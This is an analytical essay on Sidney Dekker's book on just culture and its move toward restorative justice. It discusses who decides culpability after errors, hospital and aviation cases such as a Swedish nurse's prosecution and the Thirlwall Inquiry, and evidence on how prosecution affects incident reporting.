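# Sidney Dekker's "Just Culture" and restorative just culture

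## The problem the book addresses and how its answer changed

Sidney Dekker's *Just Culture* is about how an organisation or a state should respond to people whose work went wrong and hurt someone. Dekker is a safety scientist who founded the Safety Science Innovation Lab at Griffith University in Brisbane. After becoming a full professor, he learned to fly the Boeing 737 and worked part-time as an airline pilot out of Copenhagen, according to the author's note in the book. The first edition came out in 2007 and the fourth in 2025.

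The phrase "just culture" is older than the book. It refers to how an organisation responds to incidents, and people who use it want that response to be fair to those involved and to keep staff reporting problems. Most organisations care chiefly about the reporting. According to the preface to the third edition of *Just Culture*, most people value a just culture mainly because it makes staff feel able to speak up about hazards.

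### The reporting dilemma

Dekker described the difficulty in an interview with the American patient-safety website PSNet, *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013). An organisation wants to hear everything its people can tell it about safety, "but we can't accept everything that we hear". For example, a pharmacist might report having dispensed a drug at the wrong strength. The hospital then has a chance to notice that two boxes look alike, but it also learns who made the error, as perhaps do the regulator and the patient's family.

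In *Just culture*, an article that condenses the book's argument, Dekker (2008) calls this the central paradox of accountability and learning. Employers and regulators cannot accept everything that happened, and they want other people to see that they do not. Punishing the pharmacist achieves that, but it also shows the next pharmacist that making a report can lead to punishment.

*Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) quotes the Harvard physician Lucian Leape, who told a US congressional subcommittee that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors and that staff often reported only what they could not hide.

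Aviation had already tried offering pilots immunity in exchange for reports. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for American pilots. The aviation regulator does not fine pilots or suspend their certificates for a violation, provided they report it to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot must have had a clean record for the previous five years. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. This increase is good evidence that pilots will use such a system, but weaker evidence that immunity is what persuades them, because Reason also attributes the success of such schemes to confidentiality, quick feedback, an easy form, and a separation between those who collect the reports and those who can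 punish.

Two researchers at Dekker's own lab, David Provan and Drew Rae, press this point in a podcast episode, The Safety of Work's *What is the full story of just culture (part 3)?* Provan says the whole book rests on the assumption that anxiety stops people from reporting. In his recent experience, the reporting system was more often to blame, because staff did not know what the company wanted them to report. Rae gives the example of a box on a shelf, which could become an incident when it looks unstable, when it falls, or when it hits someone. Provan's view is one practitioner's impression, but it fits Reason's list, and it implies that a fair response to incidents may be necessary for good reporting but not sufficient.

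### The standard just culture

Reason, a psychologist, gave the idea its first full treatment. He rejected both extremes. Punishing every unsafe act would be unacceptable, and so would a blanket amnesty, which the workforce would not find credible and which would offend natural justice. An organisation therefore needs agreed principles for drawing the line, the supposed boundary between acceptable mistakes and culpable acts. Reason offered a decision tree, which an investigator applies separately to each unsafe act in an accident:

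1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, the case is probably one of sabotage or something like it, and belongs with the courts.
2. Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? A medical reason mitigates this. Reason's example is a Boeing 747 co-pilot who misheard an altitude on the descent to Nairobi in 1975 while dosing himself for a tapeworm.
3. Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? If so, were those procedures available, workable, intelligible and correct? Where they were, the act is a possible reckless violation. Where they were not, it is a "system-induced" violation.
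4. Would somebody else with comparable training and experience probably have done the same? Reason takes this "substitution test" from Neil Johnston. If the answer is yes, the error is probably blameless. If it is no, the investigator looks for deficiencies in training, selection or experience before considering negligence.

The last step can excuse someone who fails the substitution test. Reason cites the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained colleague would not have worked as he did, but the technician was largely self-taught and inadequately supervised, so Reason attributes the error to the system.

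Reason places malicious damage and recreational drug use clearly beyond the line. He treats cases ranging from substance abuse with mitigation to possible negligent error as a grey area, and the rest as blameless. He thinks perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, but he bases the figure on "experience" and gives no data.

David Marx, an aircraft engineer with a law degree, brought the idea to hospital executives. His primer is meant to help them answer the question "Where do you draw the disciplinary line?" It sorts conduct under four overlapping labels, which Marx calls the "four evils": human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. In one of his cases, a phlebotomist wakes a patient to draw blood, and the patient complains about the bright lights. To turn them off sooner, she labels the tubes at the nurses' station, though she knows the rule requires her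 to do it at the bedside. There she also puts the patient's name on a stray tube, and the patient later has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. Marx classes this as human error, negligence and intentional rule violation, but not recklessness, because she did not perceive a serious risk. He then asks whether she would have told the same story if she had known she would be disciplined for intentionally breaking a rule.

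Marx used such cases to argue against two common policies. The first punishes people according to the outcome of their errors. Until recently, a Dallas hospital had scored nurses' medication errors at 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died, and a nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed. An intoxicated nurse whose patient was unharmed could therefore keep their job, while a careful nurse whose patient died could lose theirs. The second policy punishes every deliberate breach of a rule. One US airline found that over half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation, mostly habits that had developed without anyone recognising the danger. It would not have learned this if it had punished every violation. Marx preferred to judge conduct by its risk and to discipline people who consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. He gave arguments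 for and against disciplining those who were merely negligent, but he thought experience in aviation favoured letting them come forward.

The version that spread through hospitals, airlines and oil companies is simpler than either of these. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, the opening chapter of Dekker's third edition (2016), describes its three categories of behaviour, each with its own response. An honest mistake is an unintended slip or lapse that anyone could make in the same circumstances, and it calls for compassion and a look at the conditions behind it. At-risk behaviour is a choice that raises a risk the person does not recognise or wrongly believes to be justified, and it calls for coaching and warnings. Recklessness is a choice to disregard a substantial and unjustified risk, and it leads to discipline, which can mean suspension, dismissal or referral to outside authorities.

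Dekker's 2008 article takes its definition of just culture in air traffic control from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. Under this definition, front-line staff are not punished for acts "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) put almost the same words into law. The exclusions matter as much as the protection, because a controller deciding whether to report an act has to guess whether somebody else will judge that they apply.

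### The barcode on the wall

The third edition applies the three categories to a small example. The nurses on a ward all scan a barcode label that a colleague has pasted on the wall behind the patient. The ward's poor scanners read only flat, high-contrast labels, the one on the wall is easy to find and scans well, and another patient is always waiting.

This is close to real practice. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied barcode systems for giving medication at five hospitals and reported patient identification barcodes on computer carts, doorjambs and nurses' belt rings. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause, including unreadable barcodes and malfunctioning scanners.

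"Honest mistake" hardly fits the nurses, because nobody's hand slipped. If they overlooked that a label on a wall stays behind when the patient moves, or thought the time saved was worth it, they showed at-risk behaviour and their manager should coach them. If the manager decides that they knew what the scan was for and ignored the danger, they were reckless and face discipline. The scanning is the same in both cases, so the choice between coaching and discipline depends on what the manager believes the nurses were thinking.

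Reason's tree gives yet another result, a system-induced violation. The nurses knowingly broke a procedure, but the procedure was unworkable because it relied on a scanner that could not read the labels. Reason blames such violations more on the system than on the individual, though he still places them in the grey area. Marx would probably have classed the nurses with the phlebotomist. For Dekker, the lesson is that somebody has to decide which category an act belongs in, which is why he cares so much about who decides.

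The example also slightly weakens Dekker's criticism. His third edition classes the standard just culture as "shades of retribution", yet Reason's tree requires a check on whether the procedure was any good before anyone blames the person who broke it. A colleague of Dekker's who co-hosts The Safety of Work remarks in *What is the full story about just culture, part one* that Dekker tends to be "pretty harsh" in how he characterises older safety practices. The label does have some basis, because Reason also defends punishing the few "cowboys", arguing that watching them get their "come-uppance" is "not only satisfying" but marks where the boundaries lie.

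### Two sets of questions

Dekker now offers a different list of questions to ask after an incident than the standard model does. In a restorative just culture, the questions start with the person who was hurt, whereas in a retributive one they are about the rule and the person who broke it.

| Retributive just culture | Restorative just culture |
|---|---|
| Which rule did someone break? | Who was hurt, or could have been? |
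| Who broke it? | What do they need? |
| How serious was the breach, and what does the person deserve? | Who has the obligation to meet that need? |
| Which manager, department or authority decides? | What part does the community play in learning from the event? |

Dekker distinguishes retribution from vengeance. Retribution in his sense is proportionate, responds to the act rather than the person, and is limited by procedural rules. It requires the offender to give something up in return for the wrong, whereas restoration requires the repair of trust and relationships. On his website, Dekker ties this difference to two senses of "account". In retribution, an account is something you get people to pay, and in restoration it is something you get them to tell while others listen.

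Restorative justice came from criminal justice, where mediators bring offenders together with the people they harmed to work out what would help put things right. When a hospital or an airline uses it, the person in the offender's role usually meant no harm and may be badly shaken by what happened.

### From the first edition to the fourth

The first edition's title, *Just Culture: Balancing Safety and Accountability*, contains none of this restorative vocabulary. A review of *Just Culture* describes a 153-page book that uses real cases to show what happens when the law treats the mistakes of doctors, nurses, pilots and air traffic controllers as crimes. The book's main contribution was to bring that subject to readers outside the field.

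The second edition of Dekker's *Just Culture* (2012) responded to a practical problem. According to the publisher's summary, many organisations now saw that the idea was fair but struggled to build a just culture. Dekker restructured the book around what managers should do about failures that happen under their management. He opened it with the question "what is the right thing to do?" and added material on ethics and caring. The goal was still to balance learning and accountability.

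By the PSNet interview a year later, he was recommending restorative justice. He suggested that the practitioner involved in a failure should meet the patient who suffered from it, and said that this might make safety information flow more freely. The third edition then recast the whole subject as a choice between retribution and restoration, but the 2016 text also says that the two approaches need not exclude each other and that an organisation might combine "the best of both worlds".

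The fourth edition (Dekker, 2025) has a new title, *Restorative Just Culture*, and the subtitle *From Disciplinary Action to Meaningful Accountability*. It has a chapter on the limits of "flowchart just cultures" and one called "Blame fixes nothing, but what does?" The publisher's description also lists a section on forgiveness and new coverage of how to implement restorative justice in an organisation.

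Anyone who runs such a system needs to know whether the two approaches may still be combined. A European airline, for example, works under a legal definition that keeps the line in place, so it cannot simply replace one set of questions with the other. *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture*, training material from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, presents Dekker's contrast alongside that same definition. The fourth edition keeps chapters on retributive just culture and on when a mistake stops being honest. But neither its chapter list nor the publisher's description repeats the 2016 invitation to combine the two approaches, and the new subtitle suggests a move away from discipline. The third edition is therefore the one to cite for Dekker's explicit approval of combining them.

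## Who decides that a mistake is culpable

In his 2008 article, Dekker generalises from the difficulty in the barcode example. He thinks organisations put too much effort into defining which mistakes are culpable and too little into settling who decides.

### The argument in steps

According to Dekker, all the just culture guidance of the time treats culpability as a property of the act, which an investigator only has to find. An airline takes this view, for example, when it tells its staff to separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. Dekker calls the view "essentialist" and rejects it.

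He then goes through the tests that investigators use, most of them from Reason's decision tree, and shows that each one calls for a further judgement:

- **Intent.** Someone must decide what counts as intent, what would prove it, and whose expertise should settle the matter.
- **Knowing violation.** People constantly adapt written procedures, because no procedure anticipates every shortage of time or information. To call an adaptation a "violation" is already to side with the rule against the worker. After an accident it is also easy to say which procedure applied, and to forget how unclear that was beforehand.
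- **Training.** What one assessor calls a deficiency, another may call normal for the industry, or better than normal.
- **Negligence.** The definition Dekker quotes, from an aviation safety network, refers to a "reasonable level of skill" and a "prudent" person. Someone still has to say how much skill is reasonable and what a prudent colleague would have done.

Dekker accepts that people can make these judgements. He objects to guidance that implies they will not need to.

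Dekker borrows from the sociologist Howard Becker the idea that deviance is a label that other people succeed in applying. He also draws on the criminologist Nils Christie, who observed that judicial, psychiatric, pedagogical and theological systems can all deal with the same act. A court looks for a crime, while a teacher looks for something the person had not learned. Whoever chooses the vocabulary therefore largely determines the response, and may have their own reasons for the choice. For example, blaming one practitioner can reassure the public or protect powerful people from the consequences of an industry-wide weakness.

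Dekker concludes that where the line falls will always be less predictable than who draws it, once that has been settled. He adds that not knowing who will judge them, or thinking the arrangement unfair, will probably influence staff more than any written guidance. The article does not test this prediction about behaviour.

### The surgeon in New Zealand

Dekker's main example is a British heart and chest surgeon who moved to New Zealand. Three patients died during or immediately after his operations, and prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Not long before, a professional college had found serious deficiencies in his work and judged that he had managed seven cases incompetently. Its report reached the police, whose investigation led to the charges.

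Dekker sets out several other ways to read the same deaths, and each leads to a different remedy.

| Reading | What it draws attention to | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | The surgeon's responsibility for three deaths | Punishment |
| Access to the profession | Who admits surgeons, by what standard, and how a country brings foreign doctors into local practice | Tighter control of entry |
| Training and proficiency | Whether surgeons have their skills checked regularly, as airline pilots do every six months | Education and regular checks |
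| Hospital organisation | No quality control, and medical students assisting at operations in place of junior doctors | Better management |
| Politics | How money and oversight reach hospitals outside the capital | Elections and lobbying |

Dekker thinks each reading of a mistake leaves something out, and he does not claim that only one is right. He thinks that reading a mistake as something other than a crime can often do more for safety, because it leads people to ask what should change and who should change it. He calls this forward-looking accountability.

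The example is more complicated than the table shows. Dekker wants people who know the work to have a say, and in this case they did. The college judged the surgeon incompetent before the police were involved, and its report prompted the prosecution. The readings also compete less than he suggests, because a hospital can both lack quality control and employ an incompetent surgeon. The lack of quality control helps to explain why nobody dealt with the surgeon's incompetence.

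Somebody also had to decide whether the surgeon should operate on the patients on his list for the following week, and could do so without deciding whether he was culpable. Airlines routinely make this kind of decision. A pilot who fails a proficiency check stops flying until they pass, and nobody has to call the pilot negligent. Dekker mentions such checks only as one reading among several, but they show that an organisation can restrict what someone does to protect people, and consider blame later or not at all.

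### Who should judge

Inside an organisation, Dekker would have a safety department outside the chain of command, rather than the practitioner's direct manager, handle the first response to an incident. Practitioners who do the same work would help decide what happens next, especially when the decision affects a colleague's professional standing. The person involved would take part too.

Robert Wachter, the physician who conducted the PSNet interview, asked whether this amounted to a jury of one's peers. Dekker replied that he cared more about mixing ranks than mixing disciplines. If the decision concerned a surgeon, he would want a nurse from the operating theatre present, because the nurse sees different things there and may have a different picture of who could challenge whom.

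Dekker himself points out that a panel made up only of peers may sacrifice an individual member to keep courts and other outsiders away, because professional disciplinary boards exist to protect the integrity of a profession. He gives less attention to the opposite danger, that colleagues will shield one another, though he acknowledges the suspicion that professionals blame "the system" to escape the liability other citizens face.

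His evidence for including the lower ranks is a study by Terry von Thaden of how staff in American hospitals perceive justice. As Dekker summarised it for PSNet, without giving figures, doctors typically found the outcomes of just culture procedures just, while nurses typically found them unjust. His theory would predict this pattern, but the study measured perceptions, and the pattern could have more than one cause. Managers might judge nurses more harshly than doctors for similar acts. Or nurses might face discipline more often because hospitals employ them directly, whereas many American doctors work under contract and are hard to dismiss. Dekker himself gave the second explanation when Wachter asked why the harshest responses seemed to fall on nurses. A mixed panel could correct harsher judgements of nurses, but it would do little about differences in employment contracts.

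People lower in a hierarchy can also use reporting to pressure those above them. Dekker said he had seen nurses in several countries threaten to report doctors who would not do things their way. He took this as a sign that a reporting system is never neutral. It also means that adding nurses to a panel redistributes power but does not remove the temptation to misuse it.

Besides changing who judges mistakes, Dekker wants organisations to say in advance where a worker's discretion begins and ends. He thinks that however much a system improves, people in an operating theatre or a cockpit will still have to make hard decisions alone. He calls the room for these decisions the discretionary space, and he thinks the responsibility people carry within it is real and a source of pride. He finds it unfair when an organisation gives people little authority to choose and then holds them to account as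 if the choice had been theirs.

Dekker illustrates the point with an anaesthetist whose drawer held two vials side by side, both with yellow labels and yellow caps. One contained a drug that paralyses the patient and the other a drug that reverses the paralysis. Near the end of an operation, the anaesthetist took the wrong vial and gave a second dose of the paralysing drug. The patient was not harmed. When he told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and knew the risk, but none had spoken up. Dekker suspects they felt unable to influence how their drawers were arranged. Other possible reasons are fear of punishment and the habit of putting up with a nuisance.

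Dekker and the philosopher Hugh Breakey set out these ideas more systematically in a 2016 paper in *Safety Science*. They separated substantive justice, which concerns whether the rules are legitimate, from procedural justice, which concerns how an organisation establishes that someone broke a rule, what protection the accused has, and who decides. For the nurses with the barcode, the substantive question is whether a hospital may hold staff to a scanning rule when its scanners cannot read the labels. The procedural question is whether a manager who bought those scanners should judge the nurses. A hospital can satisfy one kind of justice and fail the other. The 2008 article mostly deals with procedural justice, since it stresses the choice of judge.

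### Whether some judgements are better than others

Even if culpability is only ever a judgement, some verdicts can be better than others. A medical diagnosis is also a judgement that particular people make in a particular vocabulary, and doctors have revised their categories many times. Some diagnoses are still better than others because they take more of the evidence into account and hold up under a second opinion, and the same is true of findings that someone was reckless.

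Dekker's recommendations assume that a judgement about culpability can be right or wrong. He would give prosecutors access to expertise in aviation or medicine so that they make "better judgments", and he wants peers on a hospital panel because they can tell whether an act was reasonable. Expertise could not improve these judgements if there were no right answer. Yet Dekker sometimes writes as though there is none, for instance when he says that a court cannot bring the truth about human performance into sharper focus than any other social process. It is more charitable, and probably more accurate, to read him as saying that the quality of a verdict depends heavily on who reaches it.

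On that reading, there is still a line between culpable mistakes and others. A panel of a surgeon, a nurse and a manager still needs criteria for its judgment, and the tests Dekker criticises are the obvious candidates. He grants that they "may form a good start". An accused nurse can also use written tests to point out that last year's panel treated a doctor differently for the same act, a safeguard that a well-chosen panel alone cannot provide. Dekker gives good reasons to choose the judges with care, but these do little to justify abandoning the tests.

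### Clinicians who do not clean their hands

In the PSNet interview, Wachter pressed Dekker on what a hospital should do about people who do not follow reasonable safety standards, such as a surgeon who does not believe in the checklist, or a doctor or nurse who always "forgets" to clean their hands. Wachter had written with the patient-safety researcher Peter Pronovost about balancing "no blame" with accountability.

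Dekker replied that he would consider punishment only after being "100%" persuaded that the hospital had tried every system intervention. He was thinking of managers, who can stop looking for causes in the system if punishment is available early. An administrator who has installed the washbasins and sent out the reminders can easily decide that the rest is up to the staff, even though the workload may still be too heavy or the soap and the disinfectant too easy to confuse.

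Wachter then raised the opposite worry, that staff could just as easily excuse themselves, because no system is perfect and perfecting one might cost an unreasonable amount. This would suit doctors who already think they are free to opt out. Dekker agreed that refusing to wash one's hands because of the soap's colour would be "nonsense". But he would rather ask how medical schools produce doctors with that sense of entitlement, and he compared punishing individuals to swatting mosquitoes while ignoring the swamp.

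Wachter has the stronger argument. Fixing the system may well prevent more infections in the long run, but it does not help a ward manager decide what to do this week about a colleague who refuses to comply. No hospital could meet Dekker's condition, because someone can always think of another improvement to try. In practice someone would have to decide that the hospital had done enough, which again raises the question of where to draw the line and who draws it. Dekker's warning about managers is still a good reason to make them show what they have tried before they discipline anyone, but it does not justify requiring them to have tried everything.

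### When nobody knows whether the harm was deliberate

With hand hygiene, there is no doubt about what the clinician did. A much harder case arose at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. The number of babies dying on its neonatal unit rose in 2015 and 2016, and a court later convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Melley (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Inquiry blasts hospital for failure to protect babies after nurse Lucy Letby*, that she maintains her innocence and that her defence team is trying to clear her name, with the support of dozens of scientists who question the evidence. Lady Justice Thirlwall led the public inquiry into how the hospital and the National Health Service (NHS) responded, but did not examine the convictions.

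Thirlwall's findings came out on 15 September 2026. Lowden (2026), in *Thirlwall Inquiry*, a news article for doctors, reported that Thirlwall counted the NHS's "no blame" culture among its wider failings, along with shortcomings in employment contracts and regulation. The law firm Bevan Brittan, in *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), reads this as a concern that parts of the NHS have become so intent on avoiding blame and finding system failures that they hesitate to hold individuals accountable, not as a call to return to punishment. The firm thinks such organisations have misunderstood just culture. Neither Reason nor Dekker defended an absence of accountability, and Dekker's 2008 article has a section headed "Blame-free is not accountability-free".

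Other findings make it hard to call the hospital blame-free. In Taylor's *Response to the publication of the Thirlwall Inquiry report* (2026), Rosie Benneyworth, who heads England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, stressed that staff there feared repercussions and disciplinary action for raising safety concerns. According to Bevan Brittan, the NHS's former framework for serious incidents often defaulted to front-line error and fed a culture of fear. NHS England introduced its replacement, which puts learning ahead of blame, only in 2022, years after the deaths. Managers may have been slow to confront a suspected colleague while quickly intimidating the people who suspected her, and only their slowness to confront her has anything to do with "no blame".

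The findings about who made the decisions support Dekker's central claim. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the Health Secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that clinicians had raised the possibility of deliberate harm early and that organisations and individuals repeatedly failed to act. The inquiry described an "exercise in spin" to steer away from a referral to the police. People with a reputation to protect thus had the power to say what had happened, which is the arrangement Dekker warns about. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, on the training and regulation of managers, calls the need to keep patients safe "fundamental" and makes senior managers responsible for ensuring that the hospital achieves its core purpose.

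His practical advice is weaker. In the 2008 article, Dekker tells organisations to treat an incident as a "free lesson" rather than a crisis, and to abolish penalties afterwards, such as suspension. This is sensible when a nurse has confused two boxes. But if she may be harming babies on purpose, it could leave her caring for them while colleagues look for lessons. Dekker notes that few people in safety-critical work intend harm, and he designed his scheme for the majority who don't. He gives no procedure for the period before anyone knows whether the harm was intended.

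Accepting multiple accounts of an event doesn't help much here either. The surgeon could be incompetent and his hospital poorly organised at the same time, but a baby's collapse either was or was not the result of a deliberate act. Investigators who look only at staffing and equipment might find real problems with both and never consider whether someone caused the collapse deliberately.

Safeguarding, the set of procedures for protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse, puts protection first and the finding of fact later. The Department of Health and Social Care quotes Thirlwall as saying that nobody seemed to realise these procedures apply when a member of staff comes under suspicion, and that "Suspicion is enough." She concluded that earlier action would have saved some of the babies. The chapter titles of the Thirlwall Inquiry's *The Report* indicate the length of the delay,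 dating the cases of the first four babies to June 2015 and Letby's redeployment to July 2016. Thirlwall's 17 recommendations include compulsory safeguarding training and a new protocol.

According to Bevan Brittan, staff use NHS England's "Being Fair" approach alongside the new incident framework to examine system factors and individual conduct together, in a proportionate way. This corrects any tendency to look only at the system, but the examination takes time, and a safeguarding referral cannot wait for its result. The firm's own advice also shows that the line between culpable and blameless conduct depends on who draws it. The firm says that only human error should generally be exempt from personal sanctions, so at-risk behaviour may lead to disciplinary action, whereas the usual three-category scheme calls for coaching.

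Dekker could accept most of what safeguarding requires if he stopped counting every suspension as a penalty. He argues that culpability is a judgement people make after the event. If so, a hospital can move a nurse away from patients before making that judgement, just as an airline can ground a pilot who fails a check without blaming them. Referral to the police or another outside body also answers his question about who should decide, because it takes the decision away from managers with a reputation at stake.

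A hospital with a low threshold for acting on suspicion will act against some staff who have done nothing wrong. A nurse whom the hospital removes from a ward will feel punished even if the hospital says the removal is not a punishment. If colleagues conclude that they can lose their job over a run of bad outcomes, some may also report less. A hospital that acts on suspicion therefore owes the person a quick investigation and, if it clears them, a serious effort to restore their standing.

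## Prosecution of professionals and its effect on incident reporting

When a prosecutor takes up an incident, the hospital or airline no longer has a say in whether anyone is culpable. Dekker's fullest example is a Swedish intensive-care nurse whom three successive courts held criminally responsible for the death of a three-month-old girl. She had reported the error herself, and he thinks other nurses learned from her conviction not to report theirs.

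### The Swedish nurse

Dekker (2007) reconstructed the case in *Discontinuity and Disaster*. In May 2002 a regional hospital was treating the girl's spasms with Xylocard, a brand of lidocaine. The night nurse in intensive care could not decipher the prescription from the children's ward, so she asked a doctor to help her prepare the drip. Her note in the medication log gave the amount of drug but not the strength of the product she had used, and no doctor signed it.

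The day nurse took over on a quiet Sunday morning and later followed that note to mix a new drip. The hospital kept two strengths of Xylocard side by side in the cabinet, and she used the stronger one.

| | Night nurse's drip | Day nurse's drip |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the product | 20 mg/ml | 200 mg/ml |
| Volume of the product | 10 ml | 10 ml |
| Glucose solution added | 40 ml | 40 ml |
| Lidocaine in the drip | 200 mg | 2,000 mg |
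| Actual concentration | 4 mg/ml | 40 mg/ml |
| Concentration written down | 4 mg/ml | 4 mg/ml |

A colleague checked her calculation but did not see the empty ampoules. Staff from the children's ward checked it too, and asked only why the dose was now double the 2 mg/ml of five days earlier. Soon after they connected the drip, the girl had trouble breathing and more spasms, both possible signs of too much lidocaine. The paediatrician took them as signs of too little and ordered extra doses. The girl died about half an hour after the drip began.

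Three days later the nurse came back to work, asked after the girl, and said she might have mixed the drip wrongly. She wrote a report to her superior, in line with the hospital's procedures. Someone at the hospital anonymously told a local newspaper, and the local prosecutor read the story and charged her. According to The Local's *Nurse appeal fails in baby death case*, the district court in Kalmar convicted her in December 2003, and the appeal court added a fine of fifty days' pay at the prosecutor's request. The Local's *Nurse's baby death conviction confirmed* (2006) reported that the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in April 2006, leaving her with the fine and a suspended sentence.

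Her explanation changed over time. In her report to the hospital, she recalled reading "20 mg/ml" on both the package and the ampoule, and said she had woken the following night and realised that an ampoule normally held far more. She told a lower court that she might have misread the label. In the Supreme Court, she said she had probably read it correctly but had wrongly believed that she needed 200 mg/ml. This last version matches her medication log entry of "200 mg/ml".

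Sweden's Supreme Court (Högsta domstolen, 2006) treated all these versions as attempts to find an explanation afterwards. The judges thought it did not matter which was true, because a closer look at the log or a rough check of the result would have revealed the mistake whether she had picked up, read or calculated something wrongly. She had 25 years' experience, the ward was well staffed, and she was not under pressure. She had never given Xylocard to a child, which the judges thought should have made her more careful. They accepted that the hospital's routines had serious failings but held that these did not reduce her own responsibility to check.

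Dekker argues that because she couldn't remember what she had done, the court held that she couldn't disprove having acted on purpose. The judgment doesn't support this. The judges concluded from her label and her conversations with colleagues that she had meant to make a 4 mg/ml drip, and they convicted her of negligence, which requires no intent. Dekker also writes that they called her actions "so clumsy" as to be culpable, but the Swedish word, *klandervärt*, means blameworthy.

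Dekker's other criticisms are stronger. The judges gave public confidence in health care as one ground for their decision, which has little to do with how carefully she worked. Nobody else was convicted. The paediatrician had ordered more of the drug, but he successfully argued that his doses would not have killed the patient if the drip had been correct. A later review, *The criminalization of human error in aviation and healthcare* (Dekker, 2010), adds that others reported the same kind of error to the Swedish regulator more than 300 times that year.

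The Swedish nurse is almost certainly the "Mara" of the book. The prologue, which appears online as O'Reilly's *A Nurse's Error Became a Crime*, introduces a convicted intensive-care nurse with 25 years' experience who still has her licence. The Swedish nurse also had 25 years' experience and kept her licence, and Dekker thanks her in the 2007 article for helping him understand the case.

### What a threat can deter

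In his 2008 article, Dekker concludes that the threat of prosecution deters people from reporting errors, not from making them. A penalty can deter only people who think about it before they act. The nurse made the drip ten times too strong by mistake, but she chose to write to her superior. Dekker adds that anxiety about being held to account distracts people from their work.

The Swedish judges could reply that they wanted to encourage checking, which people do choose to do. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist at Leiden University, considers this kind of argument for aviation in *Drawing the Line*, a report sent to the Dutch parliament. He found no evidence that the threat of criminal proceedings makes aviation professionals more careful, and he suspected that it draws their attention to what might interest a prosecutor. But he thought deterrence might work for conduct that people can recognise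 as wrong at the time, such as signing off equipment without a proper check. Dekker's argument is therefore sound for slips but much weaker for deliberate shortcuts.

Staff who never file a report can still find safety information used against them. Dekker's 2008 article describes several routes:

- Prosecutors can run their own inquiry alongside the safety investigation. They did so after a pipeline explosion killed three people near Bellingham, Washington, in 1999. Several employees invoked their right to silence and refused to answer the safety investigators as well as the police.
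- Many countries restrict the use of accident reports in court, but nobody can stop a prosecutor from reading a published one.
- Where the state owns the hospital or air traffic service, a prosecutor may be able to obtain incident reports under freedom-of-information law, like any other citizen.
- Safety inspectors list "violations" of regulations, and a prosecutor can treat the list as a set of possible offences.
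- Investigators can hand over an aircraft's cockpit voice recorder. Hudson quotes the international rule, which lets a state's judicial authority release recordings if it decides that this outweighs the harm to future investigations.

### What happened to reporting

An Ansett Dash 8 crashed near Palmerston North, New Zealand, in June 1995, killing four people. The pilots survived and faced possible manslaughter charges. After investigators gave the voice recorder to prosecutors, pilots sued to stop the police from using it and lost. Some soon began disabling the recorders on their flights. This is close to the behaviour Dekker predicts, but he doesn't say how many pilots did it, and switching off a recorder is not the same as withholding a report. His accounts of the outcome also differ. In the 2008 article, he writes that the law changed to prohibit public use of the recordings, but in the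 2010 review, he writes that officials planned to let the police use them when the High Court thought it necessary.

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 had to abandon its take-off at Amsterdam in poor visibility because a Boeing 747 was in the way. According to an article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the captain told the aviation police. Three controllers went on trial in 2000, and in 2002 an appeal court convicted them but imposed no sentence.

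Dekker cites a 50% fall in incident reports. The sources all describe a fall, but they differ on when it happened and which reports it affected. In 2004 FlightGlobal quoted the Dutch air traffic service as saying that controllers' reports had halved since the prosecution in 2000. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* describes a fall over the years of the proceedings, while [another document on the site](#) dates it to the convictions.

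The SKYbrary article mentions only serious incidents involving the Dutch service itself, and adds that reporting recovered after about five years. None of these accounts gives the number of reports, and the service that supplied the figure had reason to oppose prosecutions. Erik Merckx of Eurocontrol told FlightGlobal that no similar fall had appeared across Europe. This slightly favours Dekker, because a Europe-wide fall would have suggested another cause, but Eurocontrol's central reporting system was too new to provide much evidence.

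In Denmark, incident reports to the aviation authority fell and then rose. An official of the authority, in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), traces the fall to 1997, when freedom-of-information law forced the authority to reveal what reports contained. The authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. The presentation mentions no prosecution, so the prospect of publicity may have been enough to discourage reporting.

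The Danish parliament changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, except in cases such as sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity became an offence. An employer may still retrain a controller or withdraw their certificate, but not as a punishment. The immunity does not cover accidents, so a similar law for hospitals would probably not have helped the Swedish nurse.

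Before the law, Danish controllers reported about 15 cases a year of aircraft coming too close together. Two years later they reported 40 to 50, according to the head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic service, whom Hudson quotes. *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gives a rise of more than 75% in reports of flight operations and a total of 3,617 reports for 2002. The increase lasted, with an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen.

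The law that granted immunity also made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report, and the new system added categories of report that the authority had not received before. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller could keep immunity only by reporting it too. The figures show that the changes together worked, but not how much of the rise in reports came from removing the fear of punishment.

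Dekker and Laursen write that systems that moved to confidentiality "all show a huge increase" in willingness to report. One of the two sources they cite is an account of the Danish system by the same head of investigation. The Dutch and Danish figures each come from a single before-and-after comparison, with no matched group of workers whose legal position stayed the same.

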